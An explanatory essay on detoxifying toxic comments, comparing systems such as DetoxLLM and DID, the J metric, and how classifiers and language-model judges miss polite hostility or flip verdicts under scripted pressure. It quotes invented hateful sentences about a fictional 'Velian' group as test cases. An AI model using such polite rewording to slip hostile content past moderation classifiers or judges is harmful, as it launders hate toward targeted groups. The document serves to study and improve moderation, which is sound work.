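1. A language model writes an explanation of why the text is toxic.
2. The same model uses the explanation to write a non-toxic version.
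3. A separate program, the paraphrase detector, compares the two versions and adds a warning if their meanings differ.

Khondaker and colleagues kept non-detoxifiable texts in their training data and had ChatGPT write inoffensive versions that changed the meaning. In one pair, a wish that someone would fall ill and die becomes a hope that they recover. ChatGPT also labelled whether the two texts in each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers trained the detector on those labels.

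ChatGPT correctly labelled the illness pair as different. But it labelled another pair as the same, even though one version calls an Indian minister's reply to parliament worthless and insincere and the other only mentions the reply. A detector trained on labels like that may learn to miss cases where a rewrite removes criticism.

The detector's accuracy was 82.73%, so it misjudged about one pair in six. A similar model trained on general paraphrase data reached 79.33%. Khondaker and colleagues built the test from two groups of ParaDetox sentences. The first contained sentences that people had managed to rewrite, paired with their rewrites. The second contained toxic sentences that people had failed to rewrite, paired with new versions from DetoxLLM. They counted every pair in the second group as a change of meaning, reasoning that people had found the sentences impossible to rewrite.

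This is a weak test because a detector could do well just by recognising machine writing. Every pair with the "same" meaning had a human rewrite, and every pair with a "changed" meaning had a machine rewrite. Some of the machine rewrites may also have kept the meaning, since the workers' refusals were not always right.

Khondaker and colleagues also asked four fluent English speakers to rate rewrites of 200 texts, with two raters per text. The raters first decided whether the source text was detoxifiable. For detoxifiable texts, the top two grades, A and B, required a non-toxic rewrite with the same meaning, though B allowed small language mistakes. DetoxLLM's rewrites of these texts earned an A or B 67.50% of the time, compared with 40.63% for the earlier ParaDetox model.

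On non-detoxifiable texts, DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output than the ParaDetox model. The raters used a different scale for these texts, and a rewrite could get a good grade even if it changed the meaning. That is reasonable if the user sees the warning, but a rewrite with a good grade may not express the writer's view.

The warning also can't catch residual offence. "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children" still calls for exclusion, so an accurate detector would find little change in meaning and give no warning. It should give a warning for "I am worried about safety in our schools", which drops that call. A user who took the lack of a warning as approval would choose the more offensive rewrite.

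### Choosing between filtering and paraphrasing

DetoxLLM attempts a rewrite of every text and leaves the user to decide what to do with the result, but a platform with millions of comments can't ask someone to read each warning. In *To Paraphrase or Not*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe DID ("detoxifiability-aware detoxification"), a system that can filter out a comment instead of rewriting it. They tested it on comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform, and on Jigsaw's English dataset.

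DID starts with a comment that people have already labelled as toxic, along with the type of toxicity where the data includes one, such as harassment or gender conflict. A language model then applies three criteria to decide whether a rewrite is possible:

- Malicious intent covers comments so hostile that no harmless version could keep their meaning.
- Value depletion covers comments that would lose their main point along with the toxicity.
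- Semantic vacuity covers spam and gibberish, which contain nothing worth saving.

DID filters out comments that the model judges non-detoxifiable. The Velian comment should fail on value depletion, because its main point is the exclusion. Value depletion is also easier to apply as a criterion than malicious intent, since a reader can identify a comment's main point without knowing what its writer wanted.

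If the comment passes, the model describes its harmful meaning, guided by the type of toxicity. For example, comments about gender conflict often rely on metaphor or double meaning, while harassment is usually more direct. The model then writes a paraphrase based on its description.

Finally, a toxicity classifier scores the paraphrase. If the score is too high, DID returns to the first step with a record of the earlier verdict, the description of the harm and the failed paraphrase. This record helps the model avoid repeating a mistake. The model can try again or decide that the comment is non-detoxifiable, in which case the comment is filtered.

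### The rewrite that no longer mentions women

Ke and colleagues illustrate the process with a comment that girls are "obsessed" with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma, followed by a raised-eyebrow emoji. The model classifies the comment as mild gender discrimination that mainly expresses a personal view, so DID paraphrases it.

The first attempt is "Women tend to overvalue Ivy League credentials. Marriage shouldn't prioritize academic prestige." It fails the toxicity check, which is reasonable because the text is polite but still generalises about women. In the second attempt, which passes, the writer says that "some individuals" think highly of Ivy League credentials and doubts that a successful marriage has to rest on academic prestige.

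Whether the second attempt preserved the meaning depends on the writer's point. The original made one claim about women and another about marriage. The rewrite keeps a weaker version of the claim about marriage, which may be enough if the writer mainly wanted to say that degrees don't make a good spouse. But it drops the claim about women, and even the criticism, because thinking highly of a credential is not the same as being obsessed with it.

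The claim about women was probably part of the writer's point, since the comment opens with it and the model's description of the harm highlights the words "girls" and "obsessed". That makes a good case for filtering this comment under the value-depletion criterion, or at least warning the writer that the rewrite drops the remark about women. DID does neither. Its final check measures toxicity, and a rewrite can reliably lower its toxicity score by leaving out the group.

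Other users may be better off without a sexist generalisation, and perhaps nobody owes the writer a faithful paraphrase of it. These are reasons to remove the remark, but they don't justify publishing a different opinion under the writer's name.

### What the success rates count

Ke and colleagues report two success rates. Paraphrase success is the share of detoxifiable comments that the system paraphrased acceptably. Detoxification success is the share of all comments that the system either paraphrased acceptably or correctly identified as non-detoxifiable. A system can therefore raise its detoxification success by declining to rewrite non-detoxifiable comments.

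The test ran two language models on 1,000 toxic comments from each dataset. The table compares DID with a plain instruction to detoxify and with a prompt that takes the model through similar steps without the retry loop. Each pair of figures gives paraphrase success, then detoxification success, in per cent.

| Model and method | Xiaohongshu | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, plain | 47.80 / 47.80 | 79.20 / 79.20 |
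| Llama 3.3, step by step | 52.50 / 52.50 | 84.80 / 88.60 |
| Llama 3.3, DID | 61.95 / 77.40 | 85.59 / 95.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | 45.90 / 45.90 | 57.60 / 57.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, step by step | 54.29 / 63.60 | 78.21 / 80.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DID | 72.98 / 92.30 | 77.60 / 87.10 |

On Xiaohongshu, the best DID result beat the best alternative by 18.69 percentage points in paraphrase success and 28.70 in detoxification success. On Jigsaw, the gains were 0.79 and 6.60 points. With DeepSeek-R1, DID's paraphrase success on Jigsaw was slightly lower than that of the step-by-step prompt. Ke and colleagues also tested DetoxLLM, which reached 63.10% on Jigsaw but only 15.00% on the Chinese comments.

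The two rates also make it possible to estimate how many comments DID tried to rewrite. Suppose that every comment it declined counted as a success. All the failures would then be failed paraphrases, and the number of attempts per 1,000 comments would be

attempts = 1,000 × (1 − detoxification success) / (1 − paraphrase success)

For DeepSeek-R1 on Xiaohongshu, that gives 1,000 × 0.077 / 0.2702, or about 285 attempts. DID filtered out the other 715 comments. About 208 of the attempts succeeded. These whole numbers reproduce both published percentages, which suggests that the assumption is right. The plain instruction led to a rewrite of every comment, and 459 of the rewrites were acceptable paraphrases. So DID had the higher success rate but produced fewer than half as many usable rewrites.

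This may still be the better result if most of the 715 comments really were non-detoxifiable. Ke and colleagues compared DID's verdicts with human judgements on a sample of Xiaohongshu comments and found fairly strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7955 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the same calculation implies that DID filtered out only about 406 of the Xiaohongshu comments when it used Llama. On Jigsaw the order reversed, with about 667 filtered using Llama and 424 using DeepSeek-R1. These differences suggest that the verdict depends heavily on which model applies the criteria.

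They also matter for the system's purpose. Ke and colleagues argue against deleting every toxic comment because this leaves comment sections sparse and users less engaged. A platform that filtered out seven in ten toxic comments would still have much of that problem. When Ke and colleagues added DID's parts to Llama one at a time, the decision about whether to rewrite raised detoxification success by 21.60 points but paraphrase success by only 1.54. Adding the description of the harm raised paraphrase success by a further 8.95 points.

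All these figures depend on trained toxicity classifiers, which classified each paraphrase as acceptable or not. The Xiaohongshu classifier was 91.32% accurate at telling toxic comments from benign ones, but it may be less accurate on polite paraphrases, which lack the usual signs of toxicity. Ke and colleagues measured similarity of meaning separately, so a paraphrase could count as a success even if it lost the writer's main point.

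### How much is left after sorting, and the case for keeping anger

Wang and colleagues faced the same decision when they built ToxiRewriteCN, their Chinese dataset of rewrites that keep the writer's emotion. They first removed anything that earlier annotators had labelled as hate speech or an attack on a group, then used a language model to confirm that the remaining texts were toxic. They also checked by hand that each text was suitable for rewriting. This left 5,132 texts, and the model drafted a rewrite for each.

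Three native speakers then reviewed the drafts. They accepted 482 unchanged and corrected 1,085. They marked 709 of the source texts as not toxic and discarded 2,856 samples, or 56%, including their source texts, as too toxic to rewrite. A final check removed 11 of the accepted and corrected drafts, leaving 1,556.

The discarded texts had already passed a filter for hate speech and a manual check for suitability. So a category such as "general offensive language" is a poor guide to whether a text can be rewritten, and people can change their minds once they see an attempt. At the other extreme, 709 texts, about one in seven, passed all the earlier checks even though they were non-toxic and needed no rewrite.

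Wang and colleagues object to over-polite rewrites, such as the one that hid a customer's anger about a slow delivery, because they see anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what a person means. The most frequent toxic word in their dataset translates as "disgusting". It usually expresses strong dissatisfaction and often doesn't attack anyone.

In a small study of 100 examples, people preferred a rewrite that kept the emotion over a more polite one 79 times. They were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, and this wording somewhat favoured the emotional version. Still, the result suggests that more polite rewrites can lose some of the writer's intent, which toxicity scores don't measure.

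The language models in the study made some rewrites too polite and left others toxic. A classifier rated 21.53% of a small Llama model's rewrites as too polite. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest share, at 4.76%, but the classifier rated 38.50% of its rewrites as still toxic in tone. The classifier may have mistaken legitimate anger for toxicity in some of these, since o1 had removed more than 94% of the toxic words that annotators had marked.

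Over-polite rewriting most harms people who have good reason to be angry. An over-polite version of the Velian parent's "Let our kids into the bloody school, you bigots" might be "It would be lovely if the school could consider admitting Velian children", which turns a demand into a request for a favour. The rewrite "Let our kids into the school. Keeping them out is bigotry" drops the swearing and name-calling but keeps the demand and the accusation.

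### A decision procedure

Four steps cover most cases.

1. Check the text against a written definition of what counts as offensive. If it doesn't meet the definition, leave it alone, even if it is angry, badly written or about an unpleasant subject.
2. Write its main point as one plain sentence, without insults or swearing. If that sentence is inoffensive, rewrite the text and keep the writer's emotion.
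3. If the plain sentence is still offensive, look for another point in the text that is worth saving. If there is one, offer a rewrite with a warning that names what it leaves out, and let the writer accept or refuse it.
4. If there is nothing else to save, block the text.

The second step reveals the problem with the Velian comment before anyone works on polite wording, because the plain version, "Velian children should not attend our schools", is still offensive. The third step matters for mixed comments. If someone calls Velians vermin and also complains that there are 40 children in a class, only the complaint about class size is worth saving. A useful warning would read, "This version leaves out your statement about Velians."

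If a rewrite that looked straightforward turns out to drop part of the message, the writer needs to go back and add the warning to it too.

| Decision | Example | Cost if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | "I am furious that the school turned my Velian son away." | Readers, including the people it targets, see an offensive text. |
| Rewrite | "Let our kids into the bloody school, you bigots." | A hostile message reaches more people and looks more reasonable, which is toxicity laundering. |
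| Rewrite with a warning | "Velians are vermin, and there are 40 kids in my daughter's class." | A writer who ignores the warning publishes a view they don't hold. Too many false warnings make this more likely. |
| Block | "Those bloody Velians are vermin. Keep them out of our schools." | A legitimate complaint disappears, perhaps without the writer learning why. |

When it is unclear whether to rewrite or block, the relative cost of the two mistakes can settle it. Let p be the probability that the text is non-detoxifiable, L the cost of laundering a hostile message, and S the cost of silencing a legitimate one. Rewriting has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. Rewriting is therefore the better choice when

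p < S / (S + L)

If laundering is four times as bad as silencing, the threshold is 1/5, so a moderator should rewrite only when at least 80% confident that the text is detoxifiable. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but an organisation that sets even a rough ratio has to decide which mistake it considers worse.

The ratio will differ between settings. In a writing assistant, where the author can reject the result, a rewrite with a warning is often reasonable when in doubt. A platform that changes comments automatically doesn't give the author that choice, so it should block a text it would otherwise have to rewrite with a warning. Someone building a dataset can be stricter still, because discarding a doubtful text doesn't silence anyone. Wang and colleagues discarded more than half of their candidates and still had a usable dataset.

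## Checking whether the offence is gone

Researchers mostly check rewrites with automatic scores because they may have thousands to compare. These scores work well for swearing but poorly for hostile claims in polite language.

### The standard scores

The usual scores follow the three aims of detoxification. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, define them this way for English:

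- Style accuracy (STA) is 1 if a toxicity classifier labels the rewrite non-toxic, and 0 otherwise.
- Similarity (SIM) estimates how close the rewrite is in meaning to the source text. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Paraphrases should score close to 1.
- Fluency (FL) is 1 if another classifier finds the rewrite grammatical, and 0 otherwise.

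The joint score, J, is the product of the three, averaged over all n rewrites in the test:

J = (1/n) × Σ (STA × SIM × FL)

Other teams keep this formula but measure its parts differently. *AMEND* (2026) gives a rewrite a style score of 1 if it contains no word from a list of toxic words. "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children" would score 1, because no sensible list includes "safer" or "children".

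*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores used in the 2024 PAN competition with human ratings of 20 systems in nine languages. The competition had measured fluency by counting the short strings of characters that a rewrite shared with a human-written one. These counts barely correlated with human fluency ratings in five of the languages, including English, because good rewrites that used different words scored low.

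The style score in that competition was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite was neutral. Protasov and colleagues objected that this ignores how toxic the source text was. They proposed scoring a rewrite 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the source text, and 1 if it rates it at least as neutral as the human version. Dementieva and colleagues adopted a similar rule for the 2025 competition. The rule makes the score depend less on how a particular classifier is calibrated, but it doesn't help with polite hostility. If a classifier reacts mainly to rude words, it may rate the polite Velian rewrite at least as neutral as the human version, and the rewrite would then score 1.

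The human ratings have a similar weakness. Annotators saw the source text and the rewrite together and chose the more toxic one. Almost any rewrite looks less toxic next to a comment that calls Velians vermin, so the polite version would do well even if the same annotators would call it offensive by itself.

### How J can reward residual offence

Suppose that two rewrites of the Velian comment get the following scores. The numbers are invented, and STA is a probability here.

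| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| "I am worried about safety in our schools." | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The polite but offensive rewrite scores much higher than the harmless one, which has a lower similarity score because it drops the demand for exclusion. A slightly better classifier wouldn't change the order, since the offensive rewrite ranks first until its STA falls below 0.47 / (0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.58. It would still have the higher J if the classifier gave it a 40% chance of being toxic.

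Published results show the same pattern, even for toxicity that a classifier can detect. Yu and colleagues scored several systems on the ParaDetox test sentences, including YOPO, which is built on Google's T5 language model. The scores are percentages.

| Source of the rewrites | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewriters | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| ParaDetox model | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
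| YOPO | 82.27 | 89.40 | 87.03 | 62.56 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |

The classifier flagged almost 18% of YOPO's rewrites as toxic and less than 5% of DetoxLLM's, but YOPO has the higher J because it changed the text less. The ParaDetox model also had a higher J than the human rewriters, although more of its output was toxic.

The gap was wider on sentences from DetoxLLM's own dataset. The dataset's reference rewrites had an STA of 97.13% and a J of 42.97. The best system that Yu and colleagues trained had a higher J, 51.94, even though its STA was only 73.89%, meaning that the classifier rejected about a quarter of its rewrites. Some of the references deserved lower scores, because ChatGPT wrote them and often changed the meaning. But Yu and colleagues suggest that their system could replace human annotators in building future datasets, and J is weak support for that. They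 acknowledge that the system handles implicit toxicity poorly.

Giving toxicity more weight might seem like an easy solution. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tested how much the weight matters by comparing two ways of prompting a language model. One prompt asked it to change only the words that people had marked as harmful, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. Park scored each rewrite with a weighted average:

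Q = λ × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

On 30 pairs of rewrites, the local edits won 86.7% of the time when only similarity counted (λ = 0), 70.0% at λ = 0.2, 43.3% at λ = 0.4, and 23.3% when only toxicity counted (λ = 1). The choice of weight can therefore determine which method wins, and the scores provide no reason to prefer one weight over another.

Park also asked 31 people to compare 60 pairs of rewrites. For one insult containing a swear word, the local edit removed the swear word and left "You're a waste of space", while the freer rewrite was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now". The freer version won by 25 votes to 4. In another pair, the local edit changed "a dumb comment" to "a thoughtful comment", which keeps nearly every word but reverses the criticism. A similarity score based on shared words or contexts can easily miss the reversal.

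When people preferred the freer rewrite, it was most often because the local edit was still harmful (36.0% of these choices). When they preferred the local edit, it was most often because the freer rewrite had changed too much (41.7%). Park recommends reporting these two kinds of failure separately, which seems right, since a rewrite could get a J of 0.47 because it is offensive, unfaithful or badly written.

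### How well detectors recognise polite hostility

The style score and the final check in DID both depend entirely on a classifier. SoftHateBench, a collection by Su and colleagues, tests whether such systems can recognise hostility that sounds reasonable.

Su and colleagues started with 4,745 hateful posts and comments from existing research datasets. For each one, they identified the target group and the hostile conclusion, then had a language model write a calm text that leads readers to the same conclusion. They made two subtler versions of each text, one that refers to the group only indirectly and one that also disguises the hostility. The result is 18,980 texts about 28 groups.

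They tested 12 systems: three older hate speech classifiers, six general language models and three models built for moderation. The table shows the average percentage of texts flagged as hateful, and the percentages for five of the systems.

| System | Original posts | Calm argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
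| GPT5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |

The older classifiers did worst, which matters for detoxification research because the style score often comes from a classifier of the same general type as HateRoBERTa. The general language models did better, although the test did not include the strongest current ones. Qwen3Guard flagged more texts when the group was named indirectly than when it was named outright, which suggests that it reacts to coded references more than to arguments.

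These results also affect how to read earlier claims of success. Khondaker and colleagues tested DetoxLLM on implicit hate from ToxiGen and checked the rewrites with two classifiers. Most passed, which they took as evidence that DetoxLLM does more than delete toxic words. It may do so, but some rewrites could also have passed because the classifiers could no longer detect their hostility.

### Reasons to be careful with these figures

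The way Su and colleagues selected texts probably makes the fall in detection look larger than it is. They kept an original post only if more than seven of 11 automatic detectors flagged it, and they later tested several of those same detectors. They also removed calm texts that two other classifiers labelled openly hateful. This selection favoured original posts that detectors tend to catch and calm texts that some classifiers had already missed.

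People did not always find the texts hateful either. Three annotators checked 500 examples from each of the subtler tiers, and a majority found a hostile message in 85% of the calm arguments, 76% of the texts with an indirect reference to the group and 64% of the disguised ones. A system that agreed perfectly with the annotators would therefore flag about 64% of the disguised texts. The average of 21.2% is about a third of that, which is still poor, but less so than a comparison with 100% suggests.

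The main test contains no harmless texts, so a system that called everything hateful would score 100%. Gemma3-4B's high scores could partly reflect flagging too much. In a smaller test, Su and colleagues added matched texts that argued for welcoming or protecting the same groups. GPT5-mini classified 72.6% of the mixture correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1%. All three had scored above 92% on HateCheck, an older test. But the accuracy figures for the smaller test count missed hate and false alarms together, and there are none for the other nine systems.

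Rewriting tools can also raise false alarms by changing harmless text. In *TIDIER*, the study of image prompts, one small language model achieved low toxicity largely by rewriting most prompts, including harmless ones, and it often removed any mention of an identity group. A tool that did this to comments could delete "Velian" from "My Velian neighbour won the school prize" and get a good toxicity score for it.

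### Supplying the unstated premise

Su and colleagues also tried to find out why language models miss calm hostility. They gave three models the same texts again, this time adding the unstated premise that readers are supposed to infer and that supports the hostile demand. In the Velian case, it might be "Velian children make our schools dangerous."

On the disguised texts, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Also adding the unspoken rule behind the argument raised it only to 94.2%. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing steps themselves.

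A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the premise is usually hostile in its own right, so a model could flag "Velian children make our schools dangerous" without connecting it to the original text. A fairer test would also attach premises to harmless texts and count the false alarms. Either explanation supports writing down what a rewrite implies, because this gives the next checker, human or machine, a much easier sentence to judge.

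### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to judge rewrites, hoping it will catch what a classifier misses. The choice of judge can change a system's ranking, though the change alone doesn't show which ranking is right. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) ranked first in several languages on the competition's automatic scores but third when a language model judged the entries.

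In Park's study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with the majority of human voters on 67.4% of the pairs where both had a clear preference. But people and GPT-4o both usually preferred the freer rewrites, so they would have agreed often even if GPT-4o had ignored the details of each pair. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.07.

A judge might do better if it had to consider more than one point of view. *Same Same but Different* (Phan, Boyce and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-TD, a system in which language models play three roles and assess each detoxified text from different perspectives. Its preliminary analysis found four types of outcome. Some rewrites looked neutral but kept the harmful meaning, turning open hate into implicit hate, which the paper singles out as a critical danger. The evidence comes from a short conference paper and shows that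 the problem occurs in real output, but not how often.

Judges can also react to harmless features of the wording. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models label news comments that human raters had already judged. Among 1.25 million comments, they looked at those the raters had found non-toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the comments with no "you" or similar word as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

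All seven models in the study had this bias to some extent. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply was answering did not remove it. A model can also have the bias even if it agrees well with people overall. In one comparison, Haiku's ratings agreed with the human ratings better than those of Google's Gemma did, but they wrongly showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, where people address each other more often. Gemma's ratings correctly showed a slight fall.

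A rewriting tool could improve its score just by changing pronouns. A judge may rate a Velian parent's message to the school board, "You promised you would answer, and you haven't", as more toxic than a message about Velian children written in the third person. Yue and Vance measured false alarms, not missed hate, so their results don't show that third-person hostility escapes detection. A checker can easily test whether pronouns affect the judge by swapping "you" for "they" in a few dozen harmless rewrites and counting how many verdicts change.

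Models' verdicts can also be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, including the detection of toxic statements about minorities. Repeating the question, adding a meaningless string of characters or changing the order of the arguments changed 2–9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. Scripted objections, such as a claim that three reviewers had reached the opposite verdict, changed 25–71%. Another language model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62–91%.

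Most changes under pressure were for the worse, and with scripted objections, 56–63% of changes moved away from the correct answer. A judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones to change, so these percentages could arise even if it changed verdicts at random. The examples were also chosen to be difficult, and the study had no human judges for comparison. Most checking systems request one verdict without challenging it, so the 2–9% range is more relevant to them. The larger figures matter if a platform lets writers, or software acting for them, dispute a verdict.

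*Jagged Judges* also found that the size of the initial majority among the nine models better predicted which verdicts would change when challenged than asking one model repeatedly did. A checker could therefore find doubtful rewrites simply by asking several models about each one, and send the split decisions to a person. Unanimous approval still proves little, because models can all miss the same offence, as the results for calm hostility suggest.

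### A checking procedure

A low toxicity score shouldn't be enough to pass a rewrite, although a high one is a good reason to check it again. Checking a rewrite takes four steps.

1. Read the rewrite alone. The reader should know where it will appear but should not have seen the source text. The question is whether the rewrite is offensive under the written definition, not whether it is better than what came before.
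2. State what it implies. The reader writes an implied statement, a plain sentence that spells out what the text conveys without saying it. If this sentence is offensive, the rewrite fails.
3. Compare it with the source text. The reader checks whether each offensive point in the source text is still present, whether the rewrite has added a new one, and what harmless meaning it has lost.
4. Audit the rewrites that passed. A second reader checks a random sample without knowing the first reader's verdicts.

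For the polite Velian rewrite, the implied statement might be "Velian children are dangerous, so our schools should keep them out." That statement is clearly offensive, so the rewrite fails the check. To avoid reading too much into a text, the reader should be able to point to the words that support the implied statement and should consider whether an innocent reading fits equally well. For example, "The council should admit no more pupils until it has hired more teachers" implies that classes are too full, and nothing in it supports a hostile statement about Velians.

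Comparing the rewrite with the source text catches offence that the earlier steps can miss. "Perhaps some families would be happier at other schools" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know which families the writer means. The original Velian comment makes the meaning clear. Other residents who have followed the argument may understand it just as easily.

The reader should record two answers, one about the offence and one about the meaning, because combining them would bring back the problem with J. The table gives an example of each combination. The top-left example is the mild insult from ParaDetox, and the others are rewrites of the Velian comment.

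| | Main meaning kept | Main meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
| Offence gone | "Do you realize that's wrong?" | "I am worried about safety in our schools." |
| Offence still there | "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | "Velian families should pay higher school fees." |

Only the top-left rewrite passes both checks. The top-right one needs a warning to the writer. The two in the bottom row fail, regardless of their similarity scores.

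A platform with thousands of rewrites a day can't have people carry out every step. It could have a language model draft the implied statements, and have people review rewrites that mention a group or on which several models disagree, and carry out the audit. The audit is the most important step to keep, because it alone shows how often the rest of the process fails.

### Auditing the rewrites that passed

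Suppose that a platform draws 200 rewrites at random from all those that passed in a month, and a careful reader finds that 30 are still offensive. The estimated rate of residual offence among passed rewrites is 30/200, or 15%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so the platform also needs a margin of error. With p for the proportion and n for the sample size, the usual approximate 95% interval is

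p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here the interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 0.15 ± 0.05, so the true rate is probably between about 10% and 20%. If the platform passed 40,000 rewrites that month, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 were still offensive.

To narrow the interval to two percentage points either way, the platform would have to check about 1,225 rewrites. The formula also fails when the reader finds no offensive rewrites, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A common rule of thumb is that if none of n rewrites is offensive, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. So even if the reader finds none in a sample of 200, the rate could be 1.5%, or 600 offensive rewrites in 40,000.

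The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the reader's mistakes. If the reader flags 15% of the rewrites as offensive, but catches only 75% of the offensive ones and never flags a harmless one, the true rate is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. If the reader also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the estimate becomes (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or about 14%. The platform can measure these error rates by mixing in some texts whose labels a panel has already agreed on.

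It makes sense to check more of the rewrites that are likely to be offensive, but the platform must then correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Suppose that 10% of passed rewrites mention an ethnic group, and the reader checks 100 of these and 100 others. If 40 of the first hundred and 2 of the second are offensive, the estimated overall rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 5.8%, rather than 42/200, or 21%. In a more elaborate version of this method, Yue and Vance use a model's scores to help choose which comments people label, then use those labels to correct the model's errors. Because they know each comment's chance of selection, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is badly biased.

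The platform should also audit a sample of the rewrites it rejected. Otherwise it could lower the 15% simply by rejecting more rewrites, including harmless complaints from people like the Velian parent.

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how the platform weighs laundering against silencing. If it counts laundering as four times as bad, the limit is 20%. The 15% estimate is under that limit, but the top of its interval is not, and if the reader missed a quarter of the offensive rewrites, the corrected estimate would be 20%. On those assumptions, the platform would have a weak case for publishing all the rewrites that passed, and a much better case for stricter checks on those that mention an ethnic group.

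## How to label a rewrite that is still offensive

A label can describe the rewrite alone, carry over from the source text, or describe the two together, and each option mislabels some rewrites. Someone labelling "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children" first needs to know which option to use.

### Judging the rewrite alone

The simplest option is to hide the source text from annotators and ask them whether the rewrite is offensive. Most readers will never see the source text either. This option is also even-handed, because the same words get the same label whether the writer was polite from the start or used a rewriting tool.

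The drawback is that annotators miss implications. Suppose a tool turns the Velian comment into "Our schools were safer five years ago." An annotator who reads only that sentence will probably take it as a complaint about security. Residents who know that Velian children first enrolled five years ago may read it as blaming those children.

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) tested how much annotators depend on context. One group labelled 6,846 replies as hateful, opposed to hate, or neutral after reading the comment each reply answered. Another group labelled the same replies without seeing those comments, and some of the labels differed.

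Context can make a text look more or less toxic. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent conversations around short posts about eight groups. Reading the conversation moved labels towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and towards "non-toxic" for posts about the other five groups.

### Copying the source text's label

A developer who already has labels for a million source texts could copy each label to the rewrite. This takes little work and would catch the polite Velian rewrite, but it also mislabels rewrites that remove the offense, which leaves little reason to write good ones. For example, "Let our kids into the bloody school, you bigots" breaks a rule against insults. The rewrite "Let our kids into the school. Keeping them out is bigotry" insults nobody, but it would get the same label.

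Copied labels also miss any offence that the rewriter adds. In *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 harmful Arabic posts. Three native speakers checked 2,400 of the rewrites and found new content in 12% to 25%, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. Much of it may have been harmless elaboration, but added content can also be offensive, like the word "safer" in the Velian rewrite.

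Treating every rewrite in such a collection as clean is the opposite mistake. El-Haj released the human labels for the checked sample so users can filter out failures, and warns against using the full collection as a gold standard.

### Judging the pair

An annotator who has read the source text will see at once what "five years ago" might mean. But reading the source also makes annotators more lenient, because almost any rewrite looks mild next to it. Shuffling the order of the two texts, as in the ratings that Protasov and colleagues used, doesn't solve this.

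In *GPT-DETOX* (2024), three annotators read a toxic text and chose the better of two rewrites, so they could choose one that was still offensive. This was a real risk, because the paper found that prompts containing example rewrites preserved more of the content but also more of the toxicity.

Knowing the source text can also make an annotator too harsh. "I am worried about safety in our schools" sounds sinister to someone who has just read a comment calling Velians vermin, but a parent could write the same sentence after a break-in.

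### A combined rule

A better rule combines parts of each option. Labelers judge the harm of the rewrite as readers would encounter it, use the source text to help work out what the rewrite implies, and don't treat the rewriting as evidence that the text is safe.

The annotator needs to know where the rewrite will appear and roughly who will read it, because whether it is offensive can depend on both. For example, "Our schools were safer five years ago" may be hostile on the town's forum but harmless in a national survey about school buildings.

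An annotator can use the source text to choose between meanings that the rewrite's words allow, but not to add a meaning that readers of the rewrite couldn't work out. If only the source text reveals the hostility, the writer may well have a hostile motive, but the rewrite doesn't convey it.

The fact that a text was rewritten shouldn't influence its label, even though most rewrites succeed. El-Haj's annotators judged the offence gone in 87% to 93% of cases. That is a reason to check fewer rewrites, but if labellers assume a rewrite is safe because most are, their labels will reproduce the success rate and auditors will no longer find the failures. Rewriting isn't evidence of bad faith either, since many people use these tools to calm down an angry message.

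The rule still needs a written definition of offence. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) has one that suits the Velian case. Its annotators followed a platform's own policy and counted exclusionary attacks, including "calls to ban or remove a protected group from public life", as non-violent hate. A call to keep children out of school because of their ethnicity fits that description, however politely it is worded.

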